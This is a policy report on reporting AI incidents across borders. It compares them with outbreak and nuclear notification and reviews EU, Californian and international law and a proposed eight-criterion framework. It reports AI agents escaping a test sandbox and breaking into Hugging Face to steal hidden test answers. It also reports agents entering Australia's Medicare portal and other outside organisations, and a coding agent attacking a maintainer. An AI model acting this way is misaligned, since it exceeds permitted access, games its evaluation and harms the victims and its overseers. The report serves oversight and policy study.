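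### How long outbreaks take to become public

In 2010, Chan and colleagues measured the delays in hundreds of outbreaks that the WHO had listed in its Disease Outbreak News from 1996 to 2009. The median time from the first patient's symptoms or medical visit was 23 days to discovery and 32 days to the first public communication. These delays shrank by 7.3% and 6.2% a year, respectively.

Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, extended the series to 347 outbreaks. The median time to discovery fell to 20 days, while the median time to public communication stayed at 32. After the new health rules took effect in June 2007, the rate at which people discovered outbreaks was 84% higher than before, and the rate at which anyone made them public was 18% higher, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

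Discovery therefore sped up much more clearly than disclosure did. Reluctance to disclose could explain the difference, but so could the time it takes to confirm a diagnosis. The rules cannot fully explain the faster discovery, because the improvement was largest when the researchers split the sample at 2005, two years before the rules applied. The sample also contains only outbreaks that the WHO eventually published, so it leaves out any that a government hid successfully.

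In *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications*, Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues (2012) traced the earliest public source for 266 outbreaks. Governments and their health services came first in 61% of them, and other sources, such as the news media, in 39%. The median delay was 23 days when other sources came first and 33 days when governments did, though a gap of that size could be chance in a sample this small.

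More recent studies use a stricter standard, allowing seven days to detect an event and one more to tell the responsible health authority. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* covers 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022. Officials met the detection target in 54% of cases and the notification target in 71%. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* reports that Thailand met the detection target for 85% of some 1,300 events in 2024 and 2025, and the notification target for 73%. These figures describe reporting inside a country, which has to work before a government has anything to tell the WHO.

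### Chernobyl, ruthenium and Nyonoksa

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, and staff established that the contamination came from outside the plant. Soviet officials at first told Swedish diplomats that they knew of no accident. Moscow announced the accident that evening in a few sentences on the news. No treaty required more, because the IAEA had only voluntary guidelines on notification. The Early Notification Convention would plainly cover such an accident today.

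Europe built networks of sensitive monitoring stations after Chernobyl, and in September and October 2017 they picked up a cloud of ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in nuclear fuel. *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* explains that the mix of isotopes pointed to a plant that reprocesses spent fuel, and weather models to the southern Urals, where Russia has such a plant at Mayak. Russia's own weather service recorded very high deposits near the site. Russia has denied that Mayak was involved, and no country has accepted responsibility.

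Without a notification, the IAEA formally asked the European networks for their measurements, according to *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release*.

It is arguable whether the convention applied. It covers reprocessing plants, and the release crossed borders, but the release also had to be one that could affect safety in another state. *Fate and health implications of the radioactive ultrafine aerosols in the air* puts the dose to an adult in the affected part of Europe at about one microsievert, roughly what natural radiation delivers in a few hours. A government could say in good faith that this fell below the threshold. But the plant's operator could not have known in the first hours how little would reach neighbouring states, and the duty also covers accidents that are likely to cause a significant release.

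The third case was military. On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian navy test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five employees of the state nuclear company Rosatom. The nearby city of Severodvinsk posted a notice on its website about a brief rise in radiation and then removed it. Foreign seismic and sound sensors registered the blast. Rosatom said its staff had been working on a radioisotope power source for a rocket engine. American officials later said a nuclear reaction had occurred during the recovery of a nuclear-powered missile.

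Russia does not appear to have notified anyone under the convention, and it probably did not have to. The convention covers reactors anywhere, but it doesn't clearly cover a radioisotope source in a military engine, except in space objects, so whether it applied depends on which account of the explosion is true. There was also no sign of a release that mattered for safety abroad. In the days after the explosion, several Russian stations in the network that monitors for nuclear tests stopped sending data, which left other countries without readings that only Russia could supply. The stations' operators blamed communication problems.

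### The cost of notifying and the chance of being found out

A government that reports an outbreak can lose trade and travel immediately, because other states may close their borders or stop buying its goods, whatever the WHO advises. *Outbreak-Related Travel Restrictions* puts Mexico's tourism losses after the 2009 influenza outbreak at $2.8 billion. *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) explains that promises of restraint don't solve this because governments cannot credibly commit in advance to keeping their borders open. *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision* (Worsnop and colleagues, 2022) found that more states imposed border restrictions after the WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency. The virus was spreading at the same time, so it is hard to tell how many would have imposed them anyway.

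Slow reporting can also come from weak laboratories and too few staff. Worsnop's *Concealing Disease* (2019) tested both explanations, lack of capacity and unwillingness, on outbreaks from 1996 to 2014 and found evidence that unwillingness delays reports too. The people unwilling to report may work well below the national government. Field epidemiologists in *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* described local political and bureaucratic obstacles, as well as shortages of staff and tests.

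The choice can be put in one line. Let *C* be the cost of notifying and *B* the value of any help it brings. Let *p* be the chance that others discover the event anyway, and *R* the extra penalty for having hidden it. A government that looks only at these costs will notify when

*C* − *B* < *p*(*C* + *R*).

If a state loses 100 by notifying, 150 if it is caught staying silent, and nothing if its silence goes undiscovered, it gains from notifying only when the chance of discovery is above two thirds. If notifying also brings help worth 40, that threshold falls to 40%. Real governments don't calculate this neatly, and a minister may prefer a larger loss next year to a smaller one this week, which makes silence more tempting.

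African reports of meningitis come close to testing whether states notify when they have reasons to stay silent. Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, studied 54 countries across two policy changes. In 1988, after an outbreak among pilgrims to Mecca, Saudi Arabia began requiring vaccination, and countries known to have meningitis could expect extra scrutiny of their citizens. In 1996, a new international scheme began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that reported outbreaks. After the first change, a further 5% of countries each year stopped reporting any cases. After the second, the trend reversed, with 6.2% more reporting each year.

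The fall in reporting came mostly from countries with little history of the disease. It was much smaller in the 21 countries of the meningitis belt, where epidemics recur. The researchers explain that nobody would have believed a report of no cases from those countries. When they used measles reports as a comparison, the rise remained, but the fall became smaller and less certain. The evidence that help increases reporting is therefore stronger than the evidence that fear of restrictions reduces it.

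Ge tested the power to publish more directly, using the number of outbreak news items for each of 151 countries from 1996 to 2019. After 2005 the number rose more for countries that vote against the United States at the United Nations than for those that vote with it. Ge argues that politically distant countries would rather hide an outbreak because they expect harsher border closures and less aid, but that hiding no longer protects them from the closures once the WHO can reveal the outbreak without them.

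The WHO writes these items itself, so the rise might only show that it was publishing more. Ge removed the items that gave no sign of government cooperation, and the result held. But the 2005 rules also widened the duty to notify, and governments had just watched the WHO override China over SARS. The data can't separate the effect of the power to publish from the effect of either of these.

Carnegie and Carson would instead give the WHO stronger means of keeping secrets. They point to the IAEA, which has obtained sensitive information about nuclear programmes, including from other countries' intelligence agencies, by promising to protect it. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the threat of publication mostly works on governments that would rather not report their own outbreaks, while confidentiality mostly works on third parties who know something and fear the consequences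 of passing it on. A scientist in Saudi Arabia, for example, lost his job after raising the alarm about MERS, another coronavirus disease.

The ruthenium case shows that discovery alone may not be enough to make a state notify. Other countries could measure the cloud, but Russia still denied being the source. In the formula, *p* was close to 1 for the release but lower for proof of who caused it. *R* was small because no one imposed a serious penalty for the denial.

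### What a duty does for governments willing to report

Defenders of the two regimes can fairly reply that the well-known concealments are not a representative sample of how states behave. A duty to notify also gives a willing government a contact point, standard wording and a legal reason to overrule a trade ministry that objects. Thailand and Japan reported their first COVID-19 cases within days of the travellers' arrival or diagnosis, and those reports gave the world evidence of spread that did not depend on China. Japan also informed the IAEA on the day the Fukushima accident began in 2011, when the tsunami damage was visible to everyone.

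The 2009 influenza pandemic shows the benefit of honest reporting better, because nobody had all the evidence to hide. Laboratories in California and officials in Mexico each had part of it, at the end of an ordinary flu season. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* concludes that no single finding stood out, and that recognising the new virus could have taken longer without communication between countries. It also estimates that quicker testing might have brought the alert forward by about a week, still too late to contain the virus. Honest reporting therefore helps, but it may save only days.

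### What could reveal an incident inside a company

Some AI incidents are easier for outsiders to detect than others. An agent that breaks into someone else's server leaves traces there, which the victim can in principle find, though Services Australia did not. An agent that gets round its restrictions during an internal test, and is stopped, may leave no trace outside the company. A company or its government could therefore hide near misses with the least risk of discovery, even though these are the incidents from which other developers could learn with the least harm done.

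Records of an AI incident are weaker evidence than fallout. Dozens of laboratories in different countries could measure the ruthenium independently, and nobody could alter what had already landed on their filters. One company usually holds the logs of a training run, and it can delete them or never examine them. Nyonoksa is the closer comparison, because the state under suspicion controlled the equipment that produced the most important readings.

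Several groups could still play the part of the Swedish alarm or the ProMED post:

- Victims can compare notes. Several break-ins that look unrelated to the organisations concerned may point to one agent when someone puts the logs side by side.
- Outside testers see models misbehave and can keep their own records, but that helps only if their contracts let them tell someone other than the developer.
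- Cloud providers can see unusual traffic leaving their data centres, although they often can't see what a customer's model is doing.
- Employees are the nearest equivalent of the Wuhan doctors who traded messages about their patients, and they run similar risks without legal protection.
- Intelligence agencies may learn of an incident abroad but hesitate to reveal how, which is the problem that Carnegie and Carson's confidential channels address.

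None of them operates continuously, as a radiation monitor does. Inspectors with a right to see a company's logs would come closer, if the law required the company to keep them. Without something like this, *p* is low for any incident that stays on the developer's own machines. A treaty would then have to rely on *B* (help or legal protection for those who report early) and *R* (a penalty for concealment large enough to deter it even when discovery is unlikely).

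## What must already be reported, and does any of it cross borders?

The European Union and California already require companies to report some serious AI incidents to a regulator, and New York and Illinois will add similar requirements on 1 January 2027. EU authorities may share what they learn with foreign governments but do not have to. California's law lists who may receive a report from state officials, and the list includes no foreign governments. General international law has recognised a duty to warn other states of some dangers since at least 1949, but that duty does not apply well to most AI incidents.

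### What companies must tell a regulator

The EU's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. *Article 55* applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable models on the European market. They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. *Article 73* covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and those reports usually go to a national authority first. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed most duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later, so Article 73 has had little to apply to.

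Both duties depend on the Act's definition of a serious incident. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a law firm's guide, lists the four kinds of incident it covers: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Recital 115* adds that the incident may result from a model's development as well as its use.

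Article 55 sets no deadline in days. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines that depend on the incident's severity. It also adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the events that signatories report. The company then sends updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

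California's law, SB 53, has a much higher threshold. A California State Assembly committee analysis called the bill far narrower than its predecessor, which the governor had vetoed. The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and death or injury results;
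- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm, where catastrophic means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition with a shorter deadline, as Fischer and Presta explain.

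| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident caused by a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | As under Article 55 |
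| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | The authority of the member state where it happened, or the AI Office for some systems |
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or for 24-hour reports a suitable authority such as the police |
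| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially California's | 72 hours | New York State |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially California's | 72 hours | The state of Illinois |

Article 73's maximum reporting periods start when the company becomes aware of the incident, and California's start when the incident is discovered. A company that never examines its logs therefore doesn't trigger either deadline. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report with a full one to follow, much as the health regulations do. Until the company has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes.

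### Who may see a report after the regulator

Inside the EU, reports on high-risk systems cross borders. The national authority that receives a report must notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted on the report, and must take appropriate measures within seven days. Article 73 ties this process to the EU's rapid exchange system for dangerous products, which national authorities use to warn one another about products such as unsafe toys. The Commission publishes many of those warnings online. This is the nearest thing in current AI law to a route from a confidential report to a public alert, but the system was built for consumer goods and is untested for AI.

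Reports on general-purpose models have no comparable path. They go to the AI Office, and Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone involved to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and national security. But under paragraph 4, these secrecy rules do not affect the authorities' rights or duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. Paragraph 5 also lets the Commission and member states give confidential information to regulators outside the EU with which they have an arrangement guaranteeing adequate confidentiality.

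Under paragraph 5, officials "may" share information with foreign governments, but nobody has to decide whether Australia or Japan should be told. If no confidentiality arrangement exists when an incident happens, officials would have to negotiate one first. Paragraph 4 preserves existing powers to issue warnings without specifying who should use them or when. A related criticism on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) is that the Act fails to separate public disclosure from confidential disclosure to regulators. Publication can help a competitor or an attacker, whereas a regulator has a legal duty to keep the information secret. A foreign government under a confidentiality arrangement is closer to a regulator, which is an argument for sharing with it more freely than with the public.

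California's SB 53 is more specific and narrower. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents each year, which could help researchers but would come too late to serve as a warning.

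A report could therefore go from a company in San Francisco to the California government and then to the federal government. No federal law requires the federal government to pass it to another country, and Fischer and Presta point out that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts at all. New York and Illinois could hardly fill the gap in international reporting, because the US Constitution leaves foreign relations mostly to the federal government. Nothing in the published accounts of either state's law suggests a duty to inform another country.

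### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking skills. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship, and a more capable unreleased model. The Next Web reported that they exploited a previously unknown flaw in third-party software to get out of the test environment and onto the internet. They then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which is based in New York, to steal the hidden answers to their test. They spent roughly four days inside, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. Hugging Face's co-founder, Clement Delangue, had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the attack was so sophisticated.

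OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly, published a technical report and let METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigate. All of this was voluntary. California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. That fits the definition, since nobody was hurt, the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, and losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured.

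The EU heard about the breach even though the developer and the victim were both American, because OpenAI sells its models in Europe. On 31 July a Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their own incidents before they became public. Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was in talks with both companies. It's unclear from the official's statement whether OpenAI met the code's five-day limit.

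Two days later the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed in October that the office had sent such requests, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the office as investigating the two companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office sent the requests because it had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. The second case concerned an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

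The word "investigation" slightly overstates this step. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers of increasing strength, the first of which is to request information. If the answers fall short, the office can evaluate the model itself, and after that it can demand changes or restrict the model's sale. Still, a company that gives incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request faces a fine, which OpenAI did not risk when it wrote its own public account.

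Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach. Fischer and Presta doubt it, because nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and the Commission's guidance that cybersecurity breaches count is not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One gap is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before they reach the market. Sol was already on the market in July, but the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to sell.

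A later case supports this worry. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems". A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. The office may have learned what it needed that way, but informal contact doesn't trigger a deadline or create a standard record that another authority could use.

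No public account mentions the AI Office passing either company's explanation to a government outside the EU. Any failure to share them probably made little difference in the Hugging Face breach, since OpenAI announced it within weeks. But by the end of July the Commission knew that agents from two companies had broken into outside systems during tests, and any government given the details could have asked the companies what else their agents had entered. The Medicare intrusion was then six weeks old, and Australia did not learn of it for another six weeks.

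### The rest of the world

China, the other country with frontier developers, has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents since November 2025, in some cases within an hour. Those rules cover networks in general, so an AI incident must be reported only if it is also a serious cybersecurity incident.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of most other large economies. It covers the laws, guidance, strategies and pending bills of 19 countries and the EU, but not the United States or China. In August, Schwab and colleagues reported 27 provisions that require or recommend some kind of report on serious AI incidents. Fewer than 27 are legal requirements in force, because many are guidance and some belong to bills that no parliament has passed.

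Schwab and colleagues judge each provision in the survey by who receives the report, what triggers it, how soon it is due, and what happens to someone who fails to send it. Nineteen of the 27 provisions state no consequence for failing to report. Only six set a definite deadline, ranging from six hours in guidelines by India's cybersecurity agency to 15 days in the EU. Three provisions, all in EU law, place a binding duty on the company that provides the AI. The survey found no reporting provisions in Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan or the United Arab Emirates.

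None of the 20 jurisdictions has a binding duty to report near misses. The EU code defines them, but a near miss reaches the AI Office only if the company concludes that the event undermined the model's safety case. South Korea's guidelines for financial firms call for a report even when there is only a concern that an incident may occur, but they are voluntary and apply to one sector.

Many countries rely on reporting channels they built for other purposes, such as data protection or bank supervision. This is quick, and the regulator already knows the firms. But these channels keep their original reporting criteria, so an AI failure that exposes no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment may not have to be reported, however serious it is.

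Schwab and colleagues also point out that each duty requires one company or public body to report on its own affairs, and no institution in their sample is responsible for combining the reports. A fault that appears once in each of five countries could therefore be treated as five separate minor incidents. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly by Chinese researchers with foreign contributors, reaches a similar result using a different method. It assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It calls cross-border exchange of risk information a particularly evident gap.

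### Proposed repairs and a common form

The GovAI brief responds directly to the Hugging Face breach. Its seven recommendations to lawmakers in US states and the EU are, in short:

1. Make near misses reportable.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of the serious cases.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent to the company that runs it.
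5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan their repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second would extend the rules to the Medicare agent, and the fifth would give investigators something to examine. The sixth would make reporting more worthwhile for the company, as subsidised vaccine did for countries with meningitis. The Commission has already taken a small step in that direction by stating that a report under the AI Act is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. None of the seven would require governments to share information with each other.

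The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in February 2025. It has 29 fields, seven of them compulsory, in eight groups covering matters such as the harm, the people affected, the sector and the AI model. If regulators in Tokyo and Brussels both used it, they could compare incidents without converting between different categories. The European Commission issued a reporting template for high-risk systems in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), and has said that it wants to align its work with the OECD's. But the OECD framework doesn't oblige anyone to report, sets no deadline and names no office to receive reports.

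### Does international law already require a warning?

The best authority for a general duty to warn is the Corfu Channel case, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1949. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the channel, in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but the Court held Albania responsible because they could not have been laid without its knowledge and it had warned no one. The Court said Albania should have announced the minefield to shipping in general and warned the approaching ships. It based this duty on "elementary considerations of humanity", on the freedom of navigation, and on every state's duty not to let others knowingly use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

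In effect, the Court required both a notification and something like a public alert, without a treaty on mines to rely on. Because Albania controlled the coast, Britain could not gather direct evidence there, so the Court also let it rely on inference. A state whose servers an AI agent has attacked faces much the same problem when the logs are held in another country.

The judgment turned on what Albania knew, and the Court refused to presume knowledge merely because a state controls its territory. This limits how far the judgment applies to AI, because the United States does not automatically know what OpenAI knows. A reporting law could change this. International law generally treats the organs of a federal state's regions as organs of the state itself, so a report to California's Office of Emergency Services could arguably give the United States the knowledge that the Corfu rule requires.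 Some governments may see this as a reason not to require reports.

The mines were also a danger to life, and the ships had not yet reached them. OpenAI, by contrast, found the Medicare intrusion weeks after its agent had left. A duty to warn might still have applied in part, because the hole in the server was still open and the agent had taken credentials, but a court would have to stretch a rule about imminent danger to human life very far to cover a statistics website. It would be much easier to apply the rule to an agent still at large in a hospital's network.

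The UN's International Law Commission, a group of legal experts that drafts and codifies international law, came closer to a general notification rule in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. Article 8 requires a state to notify the states likely to be affected before it authorises a risky activity. In an emergency, Article 17 requires the state where the activity takes place to notify them "without delay and by the most expeditious means" and give them all the relevant information it has. Article 14 lets that state withhold data vital to national security or to protecting industrial secrets, an exception that would suit AI developers well, but the state must still cooperate in good faith and share as much as it can.

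The UN General Assembly commended the articles to governments but did not make them a treaty, so they bind states only where they reflect customary law. The Court has since confirmed part of their content, including a duty to notify and consult when an assessment shows that a planned activity risks significant harm across a border. It has not ruled on Article 17 as a whole. The articles also cover only harm that an activity causes "through its physical consequences", because the drafters had chemical plants and dams in mind. An agent that copied files would not qualify, though one that shut down a neighbour's power grid might, if a court accepted that signals through a cable are physical enough. Notice also goes only to states likely to be affected, and nobody may be able to identify them while an agent is moving from server to server.

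Under Article 25 of the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, the parties "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information" on aspects of AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This expressly includes risks that arise in research and in the private sector. The article also encourages the parties to involve other states.

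The article requires governments to exchange information, but "as appropriate" lets each one decide what to send. It has no list of events, time limit or contact point. The convention also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Parties do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect national security. A government that shared general lessons with the others once a year, but did not disclose an intrusion still in progress, could plausibly argue that it had complied.

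## Which AI incidents should trigger a notification to other states?

States should notify each other of incidents that one government cannot handle alone, of a few dangers so grave that notification should not wait for proof of harm, and of small incidents that together point to a shared fault. Governments have not agreed on such a list for AI. A 2026 framework proposes a detailed draft with eight criteria, but an assessor could reach any of its three outcomes for the Medicare breach, depending on how they read the facts.

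### Eight criteria and three outcomes

Gomez and Machado present the framework in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*. Gomez's team developed it at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce with The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit. It has two versions, and the details here come from the first. The team compared the EU and Californian rules with those in fields such as public health, nuclear safety, aviation and banking, then put its criteria into a flowchart.

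The flowchart has three outcomes. "Escalate" means governments need to act together, usually because harm has crossed a border or may do so. "Alert" means telling governments or developers, not the public, if they could help or may have the same weakness. "Discard" means no international step follows, although a national regulator may still act. Under a treaty, the first two outcomes would normally require notification.

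| Criterion | What assessors decide | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did an AI system help cause the incident, and how sure are they? | If not, discard. If the evidence is weak, keep the case open and look for more. |
| 2. Scope | Does the incident fall in an excluded field, such as military use? | If so, discard. |
| 3. Immediate danger | Has AI given expert help with a mass-casualty weapon, has someone stolen dangerous model weights, or has the developer lost control? | Any yes means escalate. |
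| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with a recent incident or near miss? | If so, assess the group as one incident. |
| 5. Harm | Is there harm in one of ten categories, and is it severe or catastrophic? | If severe or worse, escalate. |
| 6. Spread | Has harm occurred in two or more countries, or is it spreading in a way that needs action abroad? | Escalate, or alert in some milder cases. |
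| 7. Permanence | Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others? | If so, escalate. |
| 8. Near miss | Did people narrowly avoid severe harm, and could the same failure occur elsewhere? | If both, alert. Otherwise, discard. |

The ten categories of harm range from physical injury and financial loss to damage to privacy and democratic norms. Assessors rate each on a five-level scale, and a rating of 4 in any one category is enough to escalate the incident. The thresholds are adjustable so that governments with different tolerances for risk could use the same flowchart.

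Under criterion 6, confirmed harm in two countries leads to escalation, however mild the harm. Criterion 8 covers harm that people avoided, and applies only if that harm would have been at least severe.

The team also considered using intent as a criterion but dropped it, because officials can rarely establish intent in the first hours and the need to contain an incident doesn't depend on it. It dropped novelty as a separate criterion too, reasoning that an unprecedented incident with no harm and no way to spread needs no international response.

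### Dangers that cannot wait for proof of harm

Criterion 3 resembles the International Health Regulations' list of diseases that always require notification. The proposal gives three reasons for acting before harm is confirmed: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its effects.

A developer may detect that its model weights have been stolen but be unable to see what the thief does with them, perhaps in another country. Under California's SB 53, the theft becomes reportable only if someone dies or is injured. The developer may therefore have the best early evidence but no duty to report it, and may never learn of the harm that would create that duty.

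Deciding whether an incident falls under one of the three dangers still takes judgment. A chemist may have to decide whether a model gave "expert-level" help with a weapon or repeated a textbook. Weight theft counts only if the model, with its safeguards removed, would make serious misuse significantly easier. It also counts only until someone confirms that the weights are contained. Loss of control includes cases where no one has confirmed that the developer can correct an AI system or shut it down.

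### Small incidents with one cause

Grouping addresses the gap that Schwab and colleagues found, where nobody combines separate reports of the same fault. Assessors look for three kinds of shared cause. Each has its own time limit:

- about 30 days for a technical cause, such as the same model or software component;
- about 60 days for a similar setting, such as companion chatbots used by the same kind of people;
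- about 90 days for the same behaviour appearing in different models.

European financial regulation already has a similar rule. Banks and other firms must check every month for computer incidents that appear to share a root cause, and treat them as one major incident if their combined effects over six months are large enough.

A bank can group related incidents using its own records, but a single AI developer can reliably match incidents only by technical cause. Finding the same behaviour in several companies' models requires a central body that sees all their reports. The time limits for grouping incidents can also defeat their purpose. In one of the framework's test cases, analysts connected parts of a Russian influence campaign months or years after they happened. The framework has no way to reopen a group when such evidence arrives, and its list of causes does not include a shared attacker.

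### Harm that nobody can undo

The EU AI Act considers irreversibility only for disruptions of critical infrastructure, and SB 53 does not mention it. The framework makes irreversibility a separate test because some serious damage can be repaired with time and money, while a smaller loss may be permanent.

Assessors consider four layers of recovery in order: whether anyone can stop the harmful process, whether the developer can regain control, whether engineers can restore the model, its data and the affected systems, and whether society can recover what it lost, such as public trust or a working market. For each layer, they estimate *D*, the share of the earlier state that nobody can recover, from 0 (full recovery) to 1 (no recovery). If control is permanently lost, *D* is also 1 for the later layers.

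The team explains the cost of an incident with the formula

*I* = (*C* × *N* × *D*) + *C*ᵣ

where *C* is the baseline cost for each person or organisation affected, *N* is the number affected, and *C*ᵣ is the cost of reaching a new working state. Suppose a faulty model corrupts records at 1,000 firms, at a baseline cost of $10,000 each. If a fifth of the damage is permanent, the first term comes to $2 million. If officials cannot yet rule out that all of it is permanent, they should start from $10 million and revise the figure later.

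Governments should start from the worst case because they can stand down after a false alarm, but may be unable to contain damage they first rated as minor. The weakness is that criterion 7 sets no minimum for *D*. Almost every data leak has some permanent effect, so in practice the decision to notify depends on whether that effect matters abroad, and the country making the assessment may be badly placed to judge that.

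### The test on ten incidents

The team tested its framework by running ten incidents through the flowchart, then changing some of the facts to see whether the result changed. Five incidents were escalated, two led to an alert and three were discarded.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severe harm |
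| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people without their consent | Escalate | Harm in at least 12 jurisdictions |
| Researchers found an exposed database of private messages and access keys at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss that could recur elsewhere |
| Chatbot users worldwide suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Harm across borders, some of it irreversible |
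| A coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Could become severe if many agents did it |
| Indian police disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No established link to AI |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to select people and sites to strike in Gaza | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert police to violent chats by a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI was not a cause of the shooting |
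| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-generated material | Escalate | Severe harm from linked incidents |
| A linked Russian network seeded the web with disinformation for AI models to absorb | Escalate | Severe harm from linked incidents |

These cases are weak evidence that the framework works, because its designers chose them and applied their own rules, and the last two overlap. The designers chose the cases for variety, so the rate of five escalations in ten can't be used to estimate how many notices a real office would receive. The team lists exercises with governments, developers and the public as future work.

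The discarded cases also show how much the rules leave to judgment. The ricin case was discarded at criterion 1, although that criterion requires assessors to keep a case open when evidence about AI's role is incomplete. The team later wondered whether such cases need a "hold for investigation" status. If investigators had confirmed that AI helped with the poison, the case would have been escalated immediately under criterion 3.

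The detailed criteria propose no excluded fields, but the walkthrough discarded the incident involving the Israeli systems because of a military exclusion, even though the team estimated that it was the most severe of the ten. The walkthrough suggests referring such cases to another body, or at least recording them. If governments insist on a military exclusion, it would be better to state it in the criteria than to have assessors apply it without a written rule.

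The results for psychological harm also conflict. The team wrote in its discussion that the harm did not reach level 4 in any category, but its summary of results gives a combined rating of 4. The case escalates under either rating, but without criterion 6 the one-point difference would decide whether it did. The scale fits deaths and financial losses better than distress or emotional dependence, and it makes no adjustment for child victims.

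### Why existing rules miss incidents

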